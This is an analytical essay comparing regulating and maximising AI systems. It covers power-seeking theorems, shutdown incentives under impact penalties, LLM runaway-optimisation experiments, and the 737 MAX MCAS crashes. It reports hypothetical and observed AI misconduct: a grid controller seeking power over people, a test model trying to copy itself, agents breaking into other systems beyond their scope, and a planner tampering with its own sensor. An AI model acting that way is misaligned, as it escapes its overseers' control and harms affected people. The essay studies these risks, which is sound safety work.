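Both machines regulate the number of paperclips, but in different senses. Regulation is an objective for Bostrom's machine, which ranks its possible plans by how likely they are to keep the number right. A system like this can always look for a better plan. The factory instead regulates through a mechanism that triggers a fixed response when a reading is outside the permitted range, so a system of this kind has nothing to do while the reading is in range.

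A system can therefore pursue a regulator's objective by means of an optimiser's mechanism. A grid controller that searches millions of plans for the one most likely to keep the frequency at 50 hertz is a maximiser in the full sense. We can infer its target from its set point, but not how far it will go to reach that target or what it will do to people who interfere.

A pure mechanism is safe partly because it lacks information. But the heater with the faulty sensor keeps the frail occupant's room cold without responding to her shivering. A system that tracked her health could detect the mistake and correct it. This gives developers a good reason to move from mechanisms towards planners, and Conant and Ashby describe a similar move in evolution. They call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method of regulation" because it can never remove all the variation in the outcome.

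Experiments on rats show that learning lets a regulator act before a disturbance arrives. Researchers gave rats ethanol, which lowers body temperature, and always presented a signal beforehand. The drop was large on the first day and gradually disappeared by the eighth. On the ninth day, they gave the signal without ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. The rats had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with a simulated agent whose only reward was a fall in drive. Their theory also predicts that animals can learn to act on their surroundings in advance, for example by pressing a lever for warmth when a signal predicts cold.

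A system can anticipate without being dangerous. The heater with the outdoor thermometer does this with one subtraction and one multiplication. A system becomes dangerous when it can also find new responses for itself, choose among them by their consequences, and include people in its predictions. A heating system with these abilities might learn that the room gets cold whenever the occupant opens a window, and then lock the windows.

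Many real systems combine the two kinds of regulation. In a power grid, automatic controls respond to changes in frequency within seconds, while people or programs plan the next day's supply. If developers replaced the planners with a very capable AI system, the fast controls would still be simple regulators, but that would be little evidence that the whole system was safe.

It can also be hard to tell an objective from a mechanism by watching a system do its job. On an ordinary winter day, a planner and a heater with an outdoor thermometer may hold a room at exactly the same temperature. Their behaviour differs only when the planner has an option the heater lacks, such as locking the window.

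### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety shows what a planner with a regulating objective would have reason to look for. Suppose a regulator faces d kinds of disturbance and has r possible responses. Suppose also that if it makes the same response to two different disturbances, it gets two different outcomes. Then

number of different outcomes ≥ d / r

The proof is that each response can produce a given outcome for only one disturbance, so r responses can produce that outcome for at most r disturbances. With 12 disturbances and 3 responses, the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 4.

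Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* presents the good regulator theorem as a stronger version of the law of requisite variety, because it requires a regulator to have a model of the system as well as enough responses. The requirement for enough responses is easier to defend, since it doesn't depend on what counts as a model.

To reduce four outcomes to one, the regulator must either have 12 responses instead of 3 or face 3 disturbances instead of 12. Engineers routinely make both kinds of change. They install a bigger heater to handle colder weather, or insulate the walls so that the weather matters less.

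For a capable planner, these are also two reasons to gain power. A grid controller would have more responses available if it had spare generators, money, legal authority and access to other companies' computers. It would face fewer disturbances if it could control their causes, and people cause many of them. Conant and Ashby's list of disturbances at an airport includes "varying demands" alongside snow and mechanical emergencies. A grid's customers boil kettles at half-time in a football match, open factories without warning and vote for new energy policies. Its operators sometimes override the controller. The grid would be easier to run if everyone used electricity on a fixed schedule and nobody could interfere.

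A powerful regulator might therefore threaten people in a different way from a paperclip maximiser, because it has a reason to make their behaviour predictable rather than a use for their atoms. This is an inference from the law, and nobody has found a grid controller behaving this way, but it shows that the aim of keeping things stable isn't harmless in itself.

The law describes only what control requires. A regulator has a reason to acquire what it lacks only if it can work out what that is and get it. The two-kilowatt heater has too few responses for very cold weather, but it can't work out that it needs more power or obtain it.

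The pressure also depends on how precise the regulation has to be. If all four outcomes in the example are acceptable, 3 responses are enough for 12 disturbances. A room that may be anywhere from 17 to 23 °C needs far less control than one that must stay within a hundredth of a degree of 20 °C. A regulator that must be extremely precise can therefore resemble a maximiser with an unlimited goal, because more control is nearly always useful to both.

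People can also add to a regulator's range of responses. A controller that can call an operator when it meets an unfamiliar disturbance has one more response than a controller that can't, and that response can deal with many kinds of problem. Including it gives the regulator a reason to keep people involved, at least while they handle such problems better than the machine does.

### Power-seeking without maximising

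Turner and his colleagues formalised the argument for instrumental convergence. They define an agent's power in a given position as how well it could do from there, on average, across a wide range of goals. In 2021, they proved that in many environments the best policy for most goals is to stay alive and keep options open. Their proof assumed that the agent always finds the best policy. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the result doesn't need this assumption, so the assumption is not a reason to exclude satisficers or regulators.

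Their simplest example is the computer game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to death, the cherry and the apple. A maximiser chooses death in the two cases where death is worth 10, and survival in the other four.

A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes worth 5 or 10. If death is worth 0, which happens in two of the six cases, the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit are acceptable, so it survives half the time. It therefore never favours death and sometimes favours survival. Even a player who deliberately chooses the worst outcome survives in four of the six cases.

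What these players have in common is that one can retarget them by changing a setting, which here is the utility function. Let θ be the setting, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes, such as death and survival. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision-maker retargetable from A to B by a factor of n if three conditions hold:

- For every setting that makes A more likely than B, there are n ways of rearranging it that make B more likely than A.
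- Each rearranged setting is one that the decision-maker can actually have.
- All these rearranged settings are different from one another.

They then prove, by counting, that among all the rearrangements of any setting,

(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A)

In Pac-Man, n is 2, because there are two fruits and one way to die. If survival led to 500 times as many similar outcomes as death did, at least 500 out of every 501 settings with a preference would favour survival.

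The theorem covers any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, as long as B contains n copies of A and the choice as a whole has the right symmetry. This includes maximisers, satisficers, agents that usually choose the better option, and quantilizers that start with every outcome equally likely. But the theorem doesn't cover Taylor's quantilizer if its trusted distribution favours some outcomes over others.

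The theorem doesn't cover decision-makers that do the same thing whatever their setting, or those too weak to be retargeted. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate the second kind with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which the player collects keys, swords and other items from a series of rooms. The first room has a key, and a later room has a sword. An older learning algorithm called DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so changing the items' values can't make it leave. A better algorithm might stay in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword, but if someone swaps the two values, it will leave to get the sword.

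They suggest that more capable learning methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods they can apply to many tasks. If so, a general-purpose system would be especially likely to meet the theorem's conditions, whether or not it maximised anything. They call this part of the argument speculation.

### What the theorem leaves open

A tendency to seek power, in this theorem's sense, can be very weak. Averaged over the six cases, the satisficing Pac-Man player survives two times in three, as do the maximiser and someone who picks one of the three outcomes at random. This is because the player survives in two of the three outcomes. We cannot infer from this how persistently the satisficer would pursue survival if it met an obstacle.

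The random player is also more capable than it seems, because it picks an outcome at random and then brings that outcome about. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a random destination rather than turning the steering wheel at random. The theorem assumes this competence. A system that can be retargeted only over its next action may behave quite differently. For example, if four of five buttons lead to death, a system whose settings favour one button or another will usually die.

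The theorem counts settings, giving every rearrangement equal weight, but it doesn't establish how likely each one is, and developers don't choose goals at random. If nearly all of them gave their systems the one setting in a hundred that favours shutting down after a task, the other ninety-nine wouldn't matter. To make a forecast from the theorem, one has to show that real goals are spread fairly evenly over the possibilities, or that training would produce goals as if they were.

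Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge they haven't proved that anyone will build a system that seeks power over the world. They don't yet see how to apply the theorem to settings with infinitely many states that the agent can only partly observe, a fair description of the real world. They also say their results need not worry anyone if an AI system shares human interests, since people might want such a system to protect itself.

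### Which regulators the theorem covers

The owner of a simple heater can set the dial to any temperature, but no setting will make the heater buy a second one or lock a window.

A planner that ranks outcomes by their distance from a set point is a harder case. Its decision rule is of the right kind, because it decides by expected utility, but most rearrangements of a set-point function are no longer set-point functions. For example, if the set point is 20 °C and we swap the scores for 17 °C and 20 °C, the planner will rank 17 °C first, then 19 and 21 °C, then 18 and 22 °C, with 20 and 23 °C last. Nobody would order such a system, and if its makers allow only ordinary set points, the rearranged functions fail the condition that the decision-maker can actually have them.

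For such a planner, it makes more sense to count the dial's settings. Turner and Tadepalli have a similar toy example, where a decision-maker has a setting from 1 to 6 and chooses A only if the setting is 1. Suppose a planner controls the two-kilowatt heater, can buy another, and has a dial that runs from 16 to 25 °C in whole degrees. The heater can keep the room up to 20 °C warmer than the outside air. When it is 10 °C outside, the heater can reach all ten settings. At 0 °C, it can't reach the five highest, so those five give the planner a reason to buy a second heater. At −10 °C, it can't reach any of the settings, so all ten give the planner that reason.

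On this count, a regulator has little reason to seek power if people ask only for what it can already deliver. But this changes if the planner minimises the probability of ever being out of range. A second heater would then be useful at every setting and in any weather because the first might break down, and a third would be useful in case both did. The planner's reason to acquire more resources no longer depends on the setting, just as Bostrom's machine has a reason to keep checking whether its target is ten paperclips or a million.

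### Regulating an agent's own power

Designers could also make an agent's power one of the things it regulates. Turner proposes a method called attainable utility preservation, in which an agent receives a reward for its task but a penalty for changing its ability to complete a range of other tasks. A factory robot that spilled paint would receive the penalty, because the spill would make the robot less able to keep the floor clean. A grid controller that gained access to other companies' computers would also be penalised, because it could then do many things that it couldn't before.

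Turner found that the method made agents cautious in small grid worlds and in more complicated environments based on Conway's Game of Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die. In the grid worlds, it worked even when he generated the other tasks at random, so designers didn't need to list everything they wanted to protect.

Whether the agent has a reason to resist being switched off depends on what the designers compare its ability with. If they compare it with the agent's present ability, being switched off counts as a great loss, so the agent has a reason to prevent it. If they compare it with the ability the agent would have had if it had done nothing, a shutdown that was already coming brings no penalty, while disabling the switch is penalised as a gain in power. For this to work, the agent must also predict its own future abilities fairly well, and the penalty must be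 large enough to outweigh the reward for the task. Turner presents the method as a way to reduce an agent's impact, and says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power.

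## What experiments on current models show

Nobody has built a very powerful regulator, but researchers can give today's language models a regulator's job and observe their behaviour. Roland Pihlakas, who proposed homeostatic agents with several set points, did this with Sruthi Susan Kuriakose in *BioBlue* (2025). They wanted to test the common assumption that language models are safer than the classic maximiser because they only predict the next word. The models often regulated well for dozens of steps and then began pushing one quantity up without limit.

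In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested different models on different tasks and concluded that when models fail at long tasks, they mostly fail inconsistently, in ways that don't serve any stable goal. The two findings seem to conflict, largely because the teams measured failure differently.

### Language models as regulators

Pihlakas and Kuriakose used two small models, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model attempted each task ten times, for 100 steps each time. At every step, the model received the current figures, the reward for its last action and the earlier steps of the same attempt, then replied with one or two whole numbers.

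In the simplest task, each model had to keep one internal level near a target by deciding how many potatoes to eat, while random changes pushed the level up or down. Both models largely succeeded, and when they failed, the level didn't keep moving away from the target.

Another task had two levels, each with a target of 100. The levels were independent, so this was little more than the first task done twice. Eating could only raise a level, so when one was too high, the model had to eat nothing and wait for random changes to bring it down. Both models systematically drove one level far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini had both levels within five of their targets at step 41. It then kept adding to level B, which was 37 too high ten steps later and 227 too high at the end.

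Its worst published run went wrong much earlier:

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 8 | 0 | 5 | −2 | +5 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 31 | 0 | 15 | +6 | +309 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The reward got worse as B moved away from its target, so the model had feedback at every step that it was doing badly. It was still regulating A competently, so it had not simply lost track of the task.

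A third task had no targets. The model could harvest up to ten units a step, split between two resources, and each extra unit of a resource earned less than the one before. The best plan was therefore to keep the totals roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with fairly even harvests, but from step 11 it put all ten units into resource A. It finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. If the reward were logarithmic in each total, for example, another unit of B would then have been worth about seven times as much as another unit of A.

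Pihlakas and Kuriakose also added a sentence to the instructions telling the model that balancing the two totals was beneficial. This helped, but some runs still failed. In one, GPT-4o mini stopped harvesting A altogether after five steps.

The last task was to harvest potatoes from a stock that regrew faster when more of it remained, up to a limit. GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. Late in one run, it was still repeating harvests of two, three and four even though the stock was at its limit of 20. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much, which slowed regrowth, but it didn't exhaust the stock. Neither model behaved like a runaway maximiser.

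### How much the failures prove

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report in the paper how many of the runs failed. Their tables contain excerpts from runs they chose as illustrations, and readers have to work out the totals from the published logs. In a forum post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta give reasons for not averaging the runs. The failures start at different steps, and the model may favour A in one run and B in another, and an average would hide both differences. These are good reasons to publish individual runs, but the failures can still be counted. Without a count, we know that such failures happen and what they look like, but not whether to expect them in one run in ten or nine in ten.

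The post also says that models usually don't recover once their behaviour has changed. The design of the simulation may explain part of this. Only small random changes can lower the level, so a model that has overshot by thousands can't get back to 100 before the run ends, even if it stops eating. But the model in the table kept eating, though it could have stopped at any time.

Running out of memory is an unlikely cause. A hundred exchanges of a few numbers take up little of the text that these models can process at once, so most of that space was still free when the failures began. Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson (2025) reported something similar in *Vending-Bench*, where language models ran a simulated vending machine business. Every model broke down in some runs, with no clear link to when its memory filled up. They misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in odd loops,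 which doesn't look much like maximising.

### Repetition and other explanations

One explanation is that the model copies the pattern of its own recent answers instead of following its instructions. The published runs fit this explanation well. In the worst run, GPT-4o mini's additions to B rose by five each time, from 15 to 35. In the run with the balancing hint, it first divided its harvest 5 and 5, then shifted one unit at a time until it reached 0 and 10, and kept that split until the end.

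Repetition could make a model look like a maximiser even if nothing in it favours having more. The rules didn't allow negative answers, so a falling sequence had to stop at zero, but nothing stopped a rising one in the task with two levels. A model that merely continued its own trends would sometimes neglect a level and sometimes drive it up without limit, and Pihlakas and Kuriakose saw both behaviours.

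Repetition does not fully explain these results, however. A model could repeat itself just as easily with one level as with two, yet runaway behaviour never occurred with one level. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours repetition as the explanation but does not account for this difference.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest other causes, which may operate together. Reinforcement learning normally treats more reward as better without limit, so a model trained that way may default to maximising when it is uncertain. Developers may have combined several rewards, such as one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, in a sum with fixed weights. The highest total then often comes from putting all effort into one objective, as with the household robot that spends all ten hours cooking. A long, monotonous run may also push the model's internal activity into an unusual state, which they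 cautiously compare to boredom or fatigue in people.

The models didn't strictly need to see their earlier actions, so running the same tasks with only the current figures could help separate these explanations. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, repetition would be the likely cause, whereas a built-in tendency towards "more" would be more plausible if it continued.

*SimulCost* (2026) offers some independent evidence of such a tendency. It tests language models that choose the settings for physics simulations and are told that every attempt adds to the total computation. Experts who read the logs found cases where a model got an adequate result early but kept looking for the "optimal solution", when a satisficer would have stopped. They also found models that stopped too early because they ignored signs that the result was wrong or that another solution would need less computation. The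 models seem to be poor at judging when a result is good enough.

### Whether better models would drift

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini were small models when they came out in 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The two models also had to answer with only numbers. A model that could first write "B is already 24 too high, so I should add nothing" might well avoid the mistake.

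Some evidence suggests that larger models cope better with long tasks in general. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that they can carry out more steps in a row before making a mistake, and that models which reason at length can do more in a single step. One reason is that small differences in reliability matter a great deal over a long task. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless run falls below half after 69 steps, compared with 693 steps at 99.9%.

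But a regulator doesn't need a flawless run, because it can correct its mistakes. If the model adds too much to B at one step, it can add nothing at the next. The runs in *BioBlue* failed because the model stopped making these corrections. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, makes a similar distinction between an agent whose actions become less accurate and an agent whose objective shifts unnoticed. Making each step more accurate fixes the first problem but may not fix the second.

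*BioBlue* therefore can't show whether a powerful model regulating a power grid would slip into runaway optimisation. Its most useful lesson is that short tests can miss failures. A developer who had watched only the first 40 steps of the run that went wrong at step 42 would have seen a competent regulator.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele and colleagues asked more generally whether an AI system, when it does something its developers don't want, is consistently pursuing the wrong goal or is a "hot mess", their term for a system whose behaviour doesn't serve any goal.

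To find out, one can give a model the same task many times. If it makes the same mistake every time, the error is all bias. If its results scatter around the right answer, the error is all variance. Most errors are a mixture:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

Here bias is the distance between the average result and the right one, variance is the average squared distance of the results from their own average, and error is the average squared distance of the results from the right one. Incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it lies between 0 and 1. It differs from the coherence of preferences in decision theory.

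Suppose three systems have to set a room's temperature to 20 °C, and each chooses one of two settings equally often:

| System | Settings chosen | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 21 and 27 °C | 16 | 9 | 25 | 36% |
| New | 19 and 23 °C | 1 | 4 | 5 | 80% |
| Erratic | 16 and 32 °C | 16 | 64 | 80 | 80% |

The new system is better than the old one, with an average closer to 20 °C, less variation in its settings, and only a fifth of the total error. But its incoherence has risen from 36% to 80%, because bias has fallen faster than variance.

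Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models in the summer of 2025, collecting at least 30 answers to each question. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on difficult science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), as well as fixing faults in real software (SWE-bench). They also asked the models safety questions, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time.

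### Longer reasoning and larger models

The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. This held for every model and every kind of task measured.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone could explain the result. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing each model's answers to the same question, separating those with more reasoning than usual for that question from those with less. The answers with more reasoning were substantially more incoherent, even though both groups were about equally accurate, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

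A model may reason for longer because it has taken a wrong approach in that attempt, so the link between longer reasoning and incoherence doesn't show that reasoning causes incoherence. When the researchers told models to use a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for all of them except Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that unusually long reasoning is mainly a sign that the attempt is going badly.

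Larger models were not consistently more or less incoherent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, although Hägele and colleagues call this latter trend noisy. They also cite an earlier survey of 60 entities, including animals, AI models and institutions, in which those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent. Only five people ranked intelligence and six ranked coherence, so the survey is better evidence of how people use these words than of how minds work.

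Another experiment tested directly whether a model could learn to be an optimiser. The researchers wrote a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. They trained small language models to predict the program's next step, then let each model descend on its own from thousands of starting points. Larger models ended up closer to the lowest point, but as size increased, bias shrank much faster than variance, which means the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

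These models learned only by imitating single steps and were never rewarded for reaching the goal. Reinforcement learning on outcomes does reward this, so it might teach a model to correct its course in a way that imitation doesn't. The experiment is therefore better evidence about models that copy an optimiser than about models trained on outcomes.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They argue that only a vanishingly small fraction of the ways a complicated system could behave would optimise one fixed objective, so developers won't get an optimiser without considerable effort. But systems that write grammatical English are a tiny fraction of all possible systems too, and training routinely produces them. And a system can be dangerous without being an exact optimiser.

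### What a ratio leaves out

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal. In a summary published alongside the paper, they imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

One weakness in this argument is that a ratio doesn't measure how large the consistent part of the error is. The new and erratic heating systems are both 80% incoherent, but the erratic one's squared bias is sixteen times as large. To know whether an AI will reliably push the world in a bad direction, we need the size of the bias.

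The measure also has a surprising property when failures are rare. Suppose a disaster does an amount of damage L and happens in a fraction p of runs, while all other runs go perfectly. The average damage is pL, so squared bias is p²L², and the total error is pL². Then

incoherence = (pL² − p²L²) / pL² = 1 − p

A system that carries out a careful plan to seize control in one run out of a hundred therefore has an incoherence of 99%. The figure is high only because the disaster is rare, and it does not measure how purposeful the system was in the run where the disaster happened.

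This property weakens the inference that a model with high incoherence has no goal. It doesn't explain the finding about longer tasks, because models fail more often at those, and by this formula alone, more frequent failures would mean less incoherence.

The same arithmetic largely removes the conflict with *BioBlue*. Suppose a language model ends with B 200 above its target in one run out of ten, and exactly on target in the others. The average excess is 20, so squared bias is 400, variance is 3,600, and incoherence is 90%. Yet the model may have spent half of the bad run pushing B in one direction. Hägele and colleagues compare outcomes between runs, whereas Pihlakas and colleagues look at what happens within a run. Failures can therefore be unpredictable from run to run and still look like runaway maximising within a run.

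The measure also counts different kinds of failure as variance. A model may guess at a chemistry question because it lacks the relevant knowledge, break a program after 200 actions because it has lost track of an earlier change, or give varying answers about being switched off because it has no settled view. Only the last of these bears directly on whether the model has goals of its own. For open-ended safety questions, the researchers converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how spread out the lists were. Differences in wording can increase that spread even when the answers agree.

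### Errors in the objective

The tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* all had clear right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe that none of the objectives was seriously wrong. They divide bias into two parts:

bias = bias from the model + bias from the objective

The first part is how far the model departs, on average, from the objective its developers trained it on. The second is the difference between that objective and the one they intended. Hägele and colleagues worry that as models become more capable, variance and the first part will shrink towards zero, leaving the second as the main source of error. They therefore recommend more research on badly specified objectives and on reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

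A very good regulator with the wrong set point would fail in this way, with entirely consistent errors. Such a failure fits the classic alignment problem better than the paper's headline does.

Variance can also be very dangerous in a regulator. A power grid has to stay within its limits all the time, so it isn't enough for its controller to be right on average. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts makes a model more consistent. When they combined o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in inverse proportion to the size of the group. But this works only if one can collect the attempts before acting on any of them, which isn't possible when each attempt is itself a real action, such as shutting down a reactor.

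### Whether models have consistent preferences

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported what seems to be the opposite of the hot mess. They repeatedly asked language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then tried to fit a utility function to the answers. The fit was better for larger and more capable models, which also less often preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. When some of the options were lotteries, larger models valued them closer to the expected utility of their outcomes.

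Both findings can be true. The fitted function allows for some randomness, so it can still fit a model's answers well when the model prefers one outcome to another in 70 answers out of 100. The model's average ranking may be quite stable even though any single answer is uncertain. Choosing between two short descriptions is also much easier than fixing a program over hundreds of actions, and incoherence was greatest in the long tasks.

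There are reasons to doubt that these answers reveal a system of values. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found that small changes in the format of a question can greatly change the preferences models express. Forced choices are also a poor way to find out whether a model has options it can't rank. Someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a wedding album will still pick one if a form offers only those two options, and so will a language model.

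Even perfectly consistent answers would not show how a model acts when given a task. People can rank charities sensibly in a questionnaire and never donate. A model could also consistently rank a set point highest. The result is some evidence that training larger models makes their stated preferences more orderly, but weak evidence that those models will act to bring about whatever they rank highest.

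### How hard models try

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues (2025) measure the extent to which a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it, which they call goal-directedness. To separate effort from ability, they first test the model on the parts of a task and then predict how well it could do the whole.

For example, suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from blocks. Tests show that it can measure blocks accurately and stack them without mistakes, so it should be able to find the best ones. If it measures each block once, carelessly, and builds a shorter tower than it could have, it has not fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested were not fully goal-directed in this sense. Each model's score was fairly similar across tasks, and encouraging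 it to try harder made only a moderate difference.

This test is a useful check on stories in which an AI pursues every goal as hard as it can. But the researchers set the models' goals, so the test can't detect goals that a model picked up in training. A high score also wouldn't show that a model is a maximiser, since a skilful regulator could score highly too.

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) looked for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. It compared models whose developers had relied heavily on reinforcement learning with models trained mainly on human feedback, because the researchers suspected that the first group would be more inclined to seek power as a means to an end. In one case, a model given the task of making money tried to copy itself. Such cases show that a model can produce this kind of plan in a test scenario, but not how often it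 would do so in ordinary work or whether it would persist if the first attempt failed.

In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents outside these tests in which their agents had exceeded their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' systems. The agents were much more capable than the systems in *BioBlue* or *The Hot Mess of AI*, and the incidents make it hard to argue that such agents are too disorganised to do purposeful harm. But the incidents don't show whether the agents were maximising anything, because a satisficer can be just as persistent.

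## What a risk assessment for a regulating system must cover

Anyone approving a system to run a power grid or fly an aircraft needs to know how it could cause harm. Knowing that it isn't a maximiser answers only part of that question, because even a regulating system that makes no plans can kill people. One such system played a central part in two air crashes in 2018 and 2019, and the investigations suggest what to ask about any system of this kind.

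### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to its 737 MAX airliner to improve handling at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor gave a high reading for the angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Like the heater, it made a simple correction when a reading was out of range, without comparing plans or predicting what the pilots would do.

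The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS took its input from only one, as Democratic congressional staff explain in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). On 28 October 2018, a mechanic fitted a Lion Air 737 MAX with a replacement sensor that read 21° too high, and the installation test didn't reveal the error.

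The next morning, the aircraft took off from Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety investigator, reconstructs the flight. At one point, the left sensor reported 18° and the right one −3°. After the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS began pushing the nose down, and the captain used a switch to push it back up. On one occasion, MCAS moved the stabiliser from about 6.2 units to 4.7 in six seconds, and the captain took eight seconds to bring it back to 6.3. But the false reading remained, so MCAS soon started again, as it did more than 20 times during the flight.

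The captain then handed control to the first officer without telling him how much correction the aircraft needed. The next activation lasted eight seconds and moved the stabiliser from 5.4 units to 3.4. The first officer brought it back only to 3.6, and further activations took it lower. He pulled on the control column with up to 46 kilograms of force, but the aircraft kept descending and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

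On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX. The plane crashed, killing all 157 people on board, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. The two crashes killed 346 people in total.

The sensor was one of several causes. Bellamy (2019) reports that the Indonesian investigators made 89 findings, including some on pilot training, fault reporting and the oversight of Boeing's design. The congressional staff also blamed production pressure, so someone could argue that the dangerous optimiser was a company pursuing sales. That pressure may help explain why the flaw reached passengers, but the flaw itself was in a regulator that relied on one sensor and could keep repeating its correction. Engineers can make the same mistake without commercial pressure.

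### Choosing what to regulate

An assessment has to start with which variables the system keeps in range, where the limits are, and who chose them. Candia-Rivera gives a general formula for the cost of being out of range:

cost = Σ ρᵢ × Φ(vᵢ; minᵢ, maxᵢ)

Here vᵢ is a variable, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its preferred range, ρᵢ is its importance, and Φ is the penalty for a deviation. Candia-Rivera applies the formula to a machine's own condition, but a designer faces the same choices when the system regulates anything else.

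Even the choice of how to penalise deviations involves a judgement about people. Suppose the ideal room temperature is 20 °C, and the temperature swings 2 °C above and below the heater's setting, spending equal time at each extreme. If the penalty is the square of the deviation from the ideal, the best setting is 20 °C. But cold may be worse than heat for a frail occupant. If the penalty is four times as large for temperatures below the ideal, the best setting rises to 21.2 °C. An engineer can measure the temperature swing, but the factor of four depends on how much worse cold is than heat for the occupant.

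Choosing the limits is what remains of the problem of giving a machine the right values. The problem is smaller than in the classic version because nobody has to rank every possible state of the world. A landlord who sets a heating system to stay between 17 and 23 °C needn't decide how much better 20 °C is than 19 °C, and slightly wrong limits may do little harm. But people can still disagree about the limits. For example, a landlord who pays for fuel may want a minimum of 17 °C when the tenant needs 20 °C.

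*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for finding what a system has to protect. The developers list everyone the system affects, ask what each of them values, and turn each value into a loss to avoid. The paper's example is an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. Its user values privacy, so leaking a private appointment is a loss. The other people at a meeting value prompt notice, so failing to tell them about a change is also a loss. This procedure would protect the river beside the farm if someone listed the people downstream, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will. An assessment should therefore record who took part in choosing what to protect and who would suffer if that choice was wrong.

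### What the sensors miss

With two sensors, a system can detect that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, it can use the middle reading. If the sensors read 18°, −3° and −2°, the system uses −2°, and the faulty sensor has no effect. This fails if two sensors share the same fault. Boeing says it has since redesigned how the sensors work with MCAS.

A disagreement between sensors also has to reach someone who can act on it. Boeing's certified design included an alert for conflicting angle readings, but the software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional indicator that Lion Air hadn't chosen. KNKT concluded that the crew on the previous day's flight would probably have reported such an alert, and that the maintenance procedure for it would have found the fault. Boeing already knew the alert was missing, but had decided that this didn't affect safety and scheduled the correction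 for a later software update.

A second reading is a useful check only if it is independent of the first. During the flight, the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude. The controller's screen displayed the altitude that the aircraft itself was transmitting, so the answer couldn't show whether the cockpit instruments were right.

AI developers can make the same mistake. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI company whose engineers use an AI agent to write code. The agent explains its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation tends to check whether the code does what the agent claims instead of judging it afresh. Over months, the agent may also write many of the tests that the company uses to check the agent's later work. If the agent has a systematic bias, the tests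 may share it.

Unlike the heater, a capable planner might interfere with its own sensors. If its objective depends on the thermometer's reading, the easiest way to meet the target may be to move the thermometer next to the radiator. A risk assessment of a planner therefore has to cover this kind of interference as well as sensor failure.

Sensors also limit how much a regulator can correct. Wang and colleagues express this in terms of information:

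H(output) ≥ H(disturbances) − C

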